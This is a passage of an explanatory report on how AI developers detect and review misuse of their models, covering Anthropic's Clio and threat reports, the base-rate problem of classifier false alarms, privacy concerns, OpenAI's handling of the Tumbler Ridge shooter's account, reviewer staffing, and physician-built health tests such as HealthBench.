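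With the safety version of Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam. Anthropic removed them after its staff investigated. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is much less useful for detecting a single extreme case, because it works by finding similarities among many conversations. They also warn that failing to find a kind of misuse with Clio doesn't prove that it is absent.

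Anthropic has also used Clio to check its classifiers. On a sample of 500,000 conversations from late 2024, researchers compared how often the classifiers flagged each group of conversations with how worrying Claude rated that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because CVs contain many personal details and the rules forbid tracking people. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

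They also often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A missed flag doesn't always mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused. Claude's ratings, which served as the standard of comparison, also came from a model, though they agreed fairly well with human ratings on the 200 conversations that people checked.

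### Business customers

Tamkin and colleagues left Team, Enterprise and API customers out of their published results, so the million conversations came from people using Claude.ai on their own accounts. The bank analyst's work would not have appeared among them. Anthropic did monitor some business use for safety at the time by running Clio on part of the traffic through its own API, but it excluded trusted organisations with zero data retention.

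Anthropic has since filled part of the gap. In September 2025 it published its first analysis of a large fraction of its API traffic, which leaned more towards coding and office administration than Claude.ai traffic did. The January 2026 edition also covered Anthropic's enterprise API customers. For the next edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled one million conversations from Claude.ai and its API between 5 and 12 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

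These reports are about the economy, so they show which tasks businesses give to Claude. They might show that many customers use Claude to summarise financial documents, but not that the summaries omit footnotes about overdue loans. They also cover only Anthropic's own API, which excludes, for example, a bank that buys access from a cloud reseller.

In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the tool to study their own questions. Each group's study covered about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic again excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so the groups could not study uses such as a bank's automated summaries.

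### What Anthropic found in 2026

Developers also publish threat reports on misuse that their investigators have found. Anthropic released its latest on 10 September 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, here meaning training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission.

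Anthropic found an espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It links the operation to Russia. It also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three of them in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, and accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new and says they are not typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is or what share of it the company catches. Outsiders can't check most of the details, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that it is vigilant and that its Chinese rivals are copying it. The espionage case has some outside support, since Microsoft had described one of the same techniques in July.

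The biological cases show how the layers can work together. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Civilian researchers appeared to have written the application, but a military institute was to do the work, so investigators looked further and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Blocking the request alone would not have revealed the platform.

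In two other cases, researchers were studying toxins that might lead to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep information about known biological weapons from novices, and it let most of this work through, as intended. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell what a user intends in such highly technical work, and that developers also need to know who the user is and keep enough data to recognise misuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

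A developer can miss fraud if it looks at only one conversation at a time. A Chinese company used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that promised real ones. Over two weeks in April 2026, these characters talked with at least 25,000 people. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed that users were being deceived or charged. The victims were not Anthropic's customers and may not have known that Claude existed, so they had little reason to complain to Anthropic.

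Users sometimes report back to the model. The people in the Yemen case test-fired a rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had apparently failed. Anthropic learned of the test because they still needed help. In another case, a single subscriber used Claude to help build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs without Claude, so Anthropic's ban didn't stop it, and the company's records won't show what happens to the people under surveillance.

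All seven areas in the report concern misuse. The wrong dose for the kidney patient would not belong in any of them.

### Why most alarms about rare users are false

A very accurate classifier can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if the people it is meant to detect are rare enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 1 billion users, of whom 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier catches 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate).

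| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,990 | 1,009,490 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 998,990,010 | 998,990,510 |
| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Only 9,500 of the 1,009,490 flags, or 0.94%, are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of users who are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous users the classifier catches, and f is the false positive rate. When p is tiny, the share of correct flags depends mostly on the ratio of p to f. Here f is a hundred times larger than p, so there are roughly a hundred false alarms for every correct flag.

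Catching every dangerous user would raise the share of correct flags only slightly, to 0.99%. For half the flags to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to about 1 in 105,000. That rate would be hard to reach with a program that mistakes a CV for an attempt to track someone.

The calculation treats each user as one case, but many classifiers check individual messages, so false alarms add up. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a user who sends 1,000 harmless messages has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

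A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a second classifier with the same error rates reviews only the flagged users, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's. It would flag 9,025 dangerous users and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the two classifiers together would miss 975 dangerous users, while the first alone would miss 500.

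Classifiers tend to make mistakes on the same messages. If personal details in a CV set off the first classifier, they may set off the second as well. If the second wrongly flagged half of the harmless users that the first flagged, only 1.8% of the remaining flags would be correct. Account records and human investigators are valuable partly because they provide evidence beyond the words in a message.

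Flags are also much more likely to be correct for common kinds of misuse. If 1 user in 100 were sending spam, the original classifier would be right about 91% of the users it flagged. A developer may therefore police spam well but struggle to find the few people who want to build weapons, even with equally good classifiers for both.

### The privacy objection

A patient with kidney disease may tell a chatbot things she hasn't told her family. Under closer monitoring, software would examine more of what she writes, and a stranger at the company might read it. If she knows this, she may not mention the disease, and the model will then give her worse advice. Tamkin and colleagues accept that some users may find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in AI assistants.

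Monitoring can also cover lawful political activity. In the months before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude select a sample of conversations related even loosely to American politics or voting, then ran Clio on them. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is a normal part of democratic life but against Anthropic's rules. The company had reason to worry about disinformation, but its monitoring also put people who were only asking about politics under extra scrutiny.

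Others may also want to read the records, such as the parties to a lawsuit like The New York Times' case against OpenAI. Civil society experts whom Anthropic consulted about Clio raised the question of government access to such data.

Anthropic's main reply is that it can learn a lot from groups of conversations without showing analysts what anyone wrote. The evidence for this is good. Besides the company's own audit, specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the group descriptions that Anthropic planned to publish, and failed. They linked one group to a popular open-source project, but not to any person or organisation. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

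But the Imperial team tested only what an outsider could learn from published results. Anthropic gave the team a list of threats that left out the company's own use of the tool and the security of its servers. The patient may worry more about an employee who can open her conversation than about a researcher with a list of topics, and the safety version of Clio can lead an employee to her account.

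Anthropic replies that few employees have this access, that they work under strict controls, and that it doesn't punish anyone solely because Clio put them in a suspicious group. A developer that didn't monitor use at all would have missed the weapons projects. Automated sorting may also protect many people's privacy, because staff would otherwise have to read large numbers of conversations to find unexpected misuse.

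These are good reasons for some monitoring, but they don't show how much is justified. In the illustrative calculation, staff would have to read the conversations of nearly a million harmless people flagged by the classifier to find 9,500 dangerous ones. That might be justified to prevent a biological attack, but hardly to stop spam. Cost no longer limits monitoring much either, since at Clio's 2024 prices a company could summarise and sort a billion conversations for about $490,000.

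The public also has little way of knowing where a developer has drawn the line. A few laboratories hold the data on real use, and the analyses they publish often address questions they chose themselves, as Anthropic concedes in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Its pilot lets outsiders ask different questions about what users do. An audit of the safety version would have to examine how many conversations the company's employees open, what kinds of suspicion lead them to do so, and how often the user turns out to have done nothing wrong.

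## Reviewing and acting on flagged cases as use grows

A flag shows only that a program found something suspicious. Someone has to work out what the user was doing, choose a response and check that it worked. This takes longer than raising the flag, and a service with more users produces more flags.

### What follows a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT. After an automated system flags an account, a trained reviewer examines the exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier behaviour. The reviewer can drop the case, find that the user broke the rules, or pass it on for a fuller investigation.

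Suppose a user asks for a description of a school shooting. If he has spent the past month getting help with other chapters of a novel, a reviewer can probably drop the case within minutes. If he has also written about classmates he hates, the reviewer will need longer and may still not know whether he intends violence.

The mildest response is a warning. In its European transparency report for 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns the user that the company may close the account. Human reviewers usually checked the individual violations that could lead to closure. When OpenAI bans someone, it also tries to close that person's other accounts and detect new ones. The user can appeal.

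A ban achieves little if the user returns unnoticed. The next reviewer may also have less evidence than the first, because the new account lacks the old one's history. A message that would look alarming after six months of violent conversations may look like idle curiosity on its own.

OpenAI requires more evidence to report a user to the police than to ban them. Investigators assess a small number of serious cases against set criteria, and the company notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The higher threshold makes sense because a novelist reported by mistake may have armed officers come to his home, while one banned by mistake loses access to a chatbot and can appeal.

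### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Reviewers considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. The company's vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had made no report because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

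*Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). The government of British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit, alleging that the review team recommended notifying the police and that management refused, according to Diario Las Américas' *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*. Disagreement among a few employees would be normal in a hard case, but it would be more serious if managers had overruled the people whose job was to assess it. The province has yet to prove its allegation in court.

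Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who came back, but discovered this account only after police released her name.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and then herself. She was 18. Six of the eight victims were children. Some reports put the death toll at eight, while others count the shooter and put it at nine. *OpenAI updates alarm systems after murder suspect's ChatGPT use* (Lee, 2026) counts her.

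Mark Follman of Mother Jones, who says he reviewed large parts of her chat history, reported in September that the second account contained long violent fantasies and discussions of firearms and explosives. She used it on the day of the attack. OpenAI has not told him whether its systems ever flagged the account. If they never flagged it, OpenAI failed to see the danger a second time. Otherwise, either nobody reviewed the flag in time or a reviewer decided it didn't call for action, and better detection would not have solved either problem.

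OpenAI's detection and review worked well enough to get her first account banned. The company then decided not to call the police, and it failed to keep her off its service. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so OpenAI had time to reconsider, but it apparently had no reason to reopen the case.

### OpenAI's new rules

After the police identified the shooter, OpenAI contacted them. Canadian ministers summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary's letter followed two days later. She wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped assess difficult cases. OpenAI had also made its criteria more flexible, because a person planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. Under the new rules, it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

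She dated the work on these criteria to "several months" before the letter. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, but it did not answer. If they took effect before the attack, OpenAI already had a record of the account and a rule that called for reporting it, but someone would have had to apply the new rule to old cases.

The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that OpenAI would reopen old cases and report any that met the new standard. A company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Reopening old cases would add to the reviewers' workload just as looser criteria were increasing the number of new ones.

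O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone seemed fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily pause accounts where this happened repeatedly. These responses can come faster than a human review, and a mistaken pause does less damage than a mistaken report to the police.

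OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is at least 15 a week. OpenAI gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals concerned a real danger, so the total doesn't show whether the new threshold is a good one. The company plans to publish its first regular report on this work in early 2027.

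Child sexual abuse material leads to far more reports. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company sent 126,597 to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, or nearly 4,900 a week. Software can compare an uploaded image with a database of known illegal ones. A moderator can usually judge the image itself, whereas a reviewer reading a violent fantasy has to predict what someone will do later.

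### Investigations and lawsuits

Canada's AI Safety Institute had gained access to OpenAI's protocols by 10 April and was preparing a report, Solomon said in meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). British Columbia's privacy commissioner, however, opened an investigation in June after OpenAI failed to supply information about its practices and the shooter's exchanges with its applications. In September the commissioner ordered the company to produce the documents, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

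Families of victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in California. Staff and former students of the school filed 30 more in September 2026 (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

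By 18 September, OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, as Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Three days later the province filed its own suit for negligence and a defective product. It wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding, including a new school and a larger health centre at a cost of US$140 million. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it detects and reports dangerous conversations.

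On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the chat logs, with narrow redactions for material like advice on making weapons. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the police investigation as reasons for secrecy, but neither the police nor the province had asked to keep the logs sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Outsiders will be able to judge from the logs how alarming the conversations were, but they would need OpenAI's internal review records to learn why it chose not to report them. The province has called those records some of the most important evidence in the case, according to Capriel's *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026).

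### Should OpenAI have called the police?

Eby said in February that OpenAI appeared to have had a chance to prevent the killings. Tracy Vaillancourt, a University of Ottawa professor who studies violence prevention, called the decision "a missed opportunity" but acknowledged that protecting users' privacy is difficult, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*.

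The police already knew about the shooter's mental health problems and had removed guns from her home, then later returned them. OpenAI had the conversations, but there is no sign that it knew about the guns. A referral might have let the police connect the conversations with the guns, and each would have made the other more worrying. This is the best argument for a referral, and it holds even if OpenAI wasn't certain of anything.

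It is much harder to show that a call would have prevented the attack. Diario Las Américas points out that the police had never held either the shotgun used in the home or the main weapon used at the school. Officers might have visited, found nothing illegal and left.

Others object to developers reporting users to the police at all. Cynthia Khoo, a Canadian technology and human rights lawyer, warned against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement", and argued that the loss of privacy would most affect already marginalised groups. OpenAI said it avoids enforcing its rules too readily partly because an unannounced police visit can be distressing, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

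People may also be even less willing to confide in a chatbot if they could be reported to the police than if they were only monitored, and the developer would then lose its chance to notice the few who were dangerous.

A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is planning an attack, q the probability that a police visit would stop it, B the harm avoided by stopping it, and C the harm of visiting someone harmless. A referral does more good than harm, on average, when

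p × q × B > (1 − p) × C.

If preventing an attack matters 1,000 times as much as avoiding a needless police visit, and visits would stop one planned attack in ten, the company should refer anyone with more than about a 1% chance of planning one. At that threshold, up to 99 of every 100 people visited could be harmless. If visits would stop only one planned attack in a hundred, the threshold rises to about 9%.

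Eby's position implies a high q, while the history of the guns suggests a lower one. Khoo's objection suggests that C is larger than the distress caused by a single visit, because each report affects how freely everyone else can speak. Nobody has measured these quantities well enough to calculate a threshold. But the model does show a weakness in the word "imminent", since a credible plan for an attack eight months away may justify a call just as much as a plan for tomorrow, and it leaves the police more time to act.

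Psychotherapists sometimes have a legal duty to warn about a patient's credible threats, but OpenAI argued in November that the court should not hold it to the same standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). There are good reasons for the distinction. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, notes that therapists have licences and training in assessing threats, which AI companies lack (TechCentral.ie, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). Bryan Choi of the University of Colorado adds that, under current law, a chatbot doesn't have the "special relationship" with its user that a therapist has with a patient.

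But OpenAI already reads flagged conversations and decides which ones to report. A lack of expertise is a reason to follow rules set by others when making those decisions. Eby wants a federal law that sets a mandatory reporting threshold for all AI companies. Another proposal is an independent body that would write the reporting rules and assess threats while protecting users' anonymity. Either would be better than letting each company choose its own threshold in private. A legal duty to report could still make matters worse if companies protected themselves by reporting every violent story, because the police would then have to sort the reports with less information.

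### How many reviewers a service would need

In the earlier illustration, a classifier checked a billion users and raised 1,009,490 flags, more than 99% of them false. Suppose that many flags arrive every week, each takes ten minutes to review, and a reviewer spends 35 hours a week on cases. The company would need about 168,000 hours of review a week, or about 4,800 reviewers, which is more than OpenAI's workforce in March 2026.

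With only 1,000 reviewers, the company could handle 210,000 cases a week, and the backlog would grow by almost 800,000 each week. After ten weeks, a new case would wait about 38 weeks if staff took cases in order. The company would therefore have to sort cases by urgency before anyone had read them properly, and a wrong guess could delay a case until it was too late.

A second automated screen can sort the flagged cases. If it removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones, people have 18,550 cases left to review, which takes about 88 reviewers. But the screen also discards 950 dangerous users whom the first classifier caught, so the number missed rises from 500 to 1,450.

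The second screen saves less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, as classifiers often do, because it then keeps many of the first screen's false alarms. The table shows the effect, assuming the second screen always keeps 90% of the true flags.

| Share of false flags the second screen removes | Cases left for people | Reviewers needed | Dangerous users missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second screen | 1,009,490 | About 4,800 | 500 |
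| 99% | 18,550 | About 88 | 1,450 |
| 90% | 108,549 | About 520 | 1,450 |
| 50% | 508,545 | About 2,400 | 1,450 |

Ten minutes is also a low estimate for the remaining cases, since the second screen has removed the easy ones. If each case took two hours, the company would need 1,060 reviewers instead of 88. If those reviewers wrongly reported 1% of the harmless people still in the queue, the police would receive about 100 needless reports a week, several times OpenAI's stated referral rate.

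All these numbers grow in proportion to use unless the error rates fall. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled in the year to February 2026. If error rates had stayed the same, a team that had ten minutes per case at the start of that year would have had less than five by the end.

### How many people do this work

Developers publish little about how many people they employ to keep their products safe. When the largest ones declined to give figures for a Bloomberg Opinion column, the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, for an estimate. Mint reported in March 2026 that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

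Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Its count was generous in some ways, because it included temporary safety fellows and people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff" if they might work on safety. But it could not count people whose work left no public trace.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but again declined to give their own. xAI did not respond. Anthropic said that the work of all its key teams includes safety, and that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks. This objection is reasonable, since an engineer who builds a safer product may not have "safety" in their job title, but the companies could settle the matter by publishing numbers.

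Glass.ai's count would not show how many people review flagged cases even if it were perfect, because it included research on aligning models with human values. That research may prevent problems later but doesn't reduce the number of cases now waiting for review. The count could also easily miss reviewers who work for an outside contractor.

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online services, requires companies to report on how they moderate content. OpenAI's narrative report for 2024 describes human reviewers but does not give their number. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions automated tools and human intervention but also gives no headcount.

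On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives it extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These include risk assessments, independent audits and more transparency reporting (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

Very large online platforms must also report how many people they assign to moderation in each official EU language. But the paragraph that requires this, as given in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, mentions only platforms, not search engines. Because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, OpenAI may not have to publish the number even under the stricter rules. The breakdown would be useful because a reviewer who doesn't read Slovenian needs help to tell a joke from a threat in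 that language.

User reports also create work for reviewers. In September 2025, researchers using an account for a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland sent OpenAI 20 reports of harmful answers from ChatGPT. Within two weeks they received one reply, which didn't identify the report it concerned, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, and the Center campaigns against technology companies' handling of harmful content. OpenAI may have read reports it didn't answer, but users who report a dangerous answer and get no reply can't know that.

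### Whether AI can do the reviewing

AI already does some of this work. OpenAI's detection systems include reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Clio can summarise conversations cheaply, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

AI also has an advantage in reading long histories. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues that a credible threat becomes recognisable only through patterns of behaviour across several sessions. A reviewer with ten minutes can't read six months of conversations, but a model can search them and show her the relevant passages, so she can spend her time judging the case.

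Barez also says that current technology can't reliably tell a crime writer from someone planning a crime, and a longer history won't always help. A careful planner may reveal nothing in any session, and a model that shares the chatbot's weaknesses may accept the same false explanation the chatbot did.

Published measurements are of little use for assessing this kind of judgement. TikTok (2025) reported that its moderation systems were 99.2% accurate in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. If that means 99.2% of the removals were correct, about 220,000 were wrong, and the figure leaves out any violations the systems missed. The figure also comes from the company itself, and deciding whether a video breaks a rule is usually easier than deciding whether a person will carry out a threat.

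The section on accuracy and error rates in OpenAI's report for 2024 describes a new version of the company's moderation model. The new version scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test that combined the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught, and it improved in almost all the languages tested. But a relative gain doesn't show how often the model is still wrong, and the test didn't cover decisions about whom to report to the police.

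OpenAI's referral total for 2026 isn't enough to evaluate AI-assisted review either, because it doesn't show how often people overturned the model's recommendations or how many dangerous users the model had dismissed.

The number of dangerous users dismissed is especially hard to measure. In the illustration, the second screen dismisses about 991,000 users, of whom 950 are dangerous, or roughly one in 1,040. If the company checked 1,000 dismissed cases at random, it would expect to find about one mistake. To find 100, enough for a reasonably precise error rate, it would have to check about 104,000 cases, which would occupy nearly 500 reviewers for a week. If the company employed only the 88 reviewers needed to run the screen, the check would take them more than five weeks of full-time work.

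## Whether developers have the expertise of the fields they serve

A reviewer who doesn't know what a safe dose is will miss a dangerous one, even with unlimited time. For a developer, domain expertise means knowing what counts as a good answer in a field, what usually goes wrong there, and how people work in each setting where they use the model.

Some of this knowledge is the same at every institution in a field. Certain painkillers are dangerous for patients with failing kidneys in any hospital, and the footnotes to a borrower's accounts matter at any bank. A developer can therefore test every new model on both facts.

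Local knowledge is much harder to test. A night nurse on one ward may have to phone a doctor at another site before she changes a dose. One court may reject a document that a nearby court would accept, and a trading desk may have its own limit on what it holds overnight. A developer can't collect all these facts because they change without notice and often nobody has written them down. A model's answer can therefore pass a test of medical knowledge and still tell the nurse to do something her ward doesn't allow.

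### How developers obtain expertise

Developers hire some specialists as employees. Dr. Sara Johansen, for example, is OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy. An employee can follow a product from design through its release and afterward, but a few employees can't know every specialty.

Panels of outside professionals offer a wider range of expertise. The physicians who helped OpenAI build its health tests include staff of UPMC in Pittsburgh and Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, according to Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. People who work in hospitals know current practice, but on a panel they judge the answers the company gives them, which may not include the ones causing problems.

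Partner firms bring their own experts and customers. OpenAI has worked with Color Health on an app for planning cancer care and with UTHealth Houston on tools for medical training and bedside care. But partners may not share what they learn, or it may apply only to their own products.

Developers can also place engineers with large customers, which is probably the best way to pick up local knowledge. An engineer who spends two months with a bank's analysts may find out why they distrust the model's summaries. But she learns about only one bank, and this approach doesn't reach people who use the model on their own, such as patients at home.

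### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, a public test of how well models answer health questions, in May 2025. It built the test with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Together, the physicians covered 49 languages and 26 medical specialties. The test has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria. Models generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

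The model under test writes the next reply in a conversation. A second model then judges whether the reply meets each criterion. Some criteria describe what a good answer should contain, and others describe what it should avoid. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the highest total possible.

Suppose the kidney patient asks about her painkiller, and physicians have set four criteria for grading the reply. With point values invented for this example, a reply earns 10 points for warning her against the drug, 5 for asking what else she takes, and 5 for telling her to call her doctor, and it loses 8 for calling an ordinary dose safe. A reply that asks about her other medicines and tells her to call her doctor, but calls an ordinary dose safe, gets 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 of the 20 possible points, or 10%.

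The method depends on the second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judging the criteria much as a physician would. OpenAI measured how well the model's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts using macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". For "met", F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the model's "met" verdicts that the physician also gave, and R is the share of the physician's "met" verdicts that the model also gave. Physicians marked about 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with them about 77% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44.

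GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an outside study that reused the criteria to grade Google's AI search summaries, got 0.707 on a sample of 3,000 of the graded answers, which supports the published figure. The score is also close to the level of agreement between physicians. For *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 judgements on the same answers, and the macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers.

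### How far physicians agree

A grader that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other is reassuring only if physicians agree often. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, usually two per case, and found that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Two people who each randomly marked 77% of criteria as "met" would agree in about 65% of cases, so the physicians' agreement rate was about 13 percentage points higher than chance.

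Most of the variation in HealthBench verdicts came from the particular case. Differences in how strict each physician was explained just 2.4% of it, and removing the most unusual graders hardly changed the rate of disagreement. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI chose poor physicians. For comparison, pathologists who examine breast biopsies agree about 75% of the time, and only 48% of the time on one kind of borderline case.

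Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that a developer could address. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. But missing context accounted for only about 3% of the variation, so fuller case descriptions would reduce disagreement only a little.

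HealthBench can still catch serious errors, since physicians tend to agree about answers that are plainly good or bad. It is less useful for testing local knowledge, because its 262 physicians can't cover most of the 1,560 combinations of 60 countries and 26 specialties unless many have worked in several countries. Even a physician who knows how Kenyan hospitals treat kidney disease may not know what a particular clinic in Kisumu has in stock.

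### The successors to HealthBench

In April 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which tests clinical consultations, documentation and research. About a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses. GPT-5.4, running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Outside that product, the same model scored 48.1.

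OpenAI designed this test and ran its own products on it, as The Decoder points out, although outsiders can inspect the data. The physicians may have scored low because a test with many criteria rewards thorough answers, and a busy doctor who writes three sentences may leave out things that her patient didn't need to hear. Google researchers also warn that models acting as graders tend to favour long answers and answers like their own, and they recommend a grader from a different family of models (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*).

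In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) described a comparison that relied on people instead. One group of physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, and another group compared them with replies from several models. Across 3,500 reviewed replies, the reviewers rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above those from physicians. This is stronger evidence that the model can write a good medical answer, but patients may also be worth asking. Barr's *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), a trial of a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for appointments, found no significant correlation between clinicians' ratings and what patients reported.

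OpenAI's panel of physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers by then. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so that total was less than 0.1% of one week's messages. Software therefore has to do nearly all of the checking, although the panel can set a standard.

### Suicide, psychosis and dependence

OpenAI also asked clinicians for help with conversations for which no textbook gives the right reply. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 900 million weekly users ChatGPT had a few months later, that would be about 1.35 million people.

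The company wrote detailed guides to the warning signs and to good and bad replies, had outside specialists review its definitions, retrained the model and measured the results. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners took part. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the model's replies or gave general advice, so the number who rated replies may be much smaller than 170.

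The specialists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI separately ran automated tests comparing the new version with the previous GPT-5.

| Subject | Replies that specialists reviewed | Drop in undesired replies since GPT-4o | Automated score, previous GPT-5 | Automated score, new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
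| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
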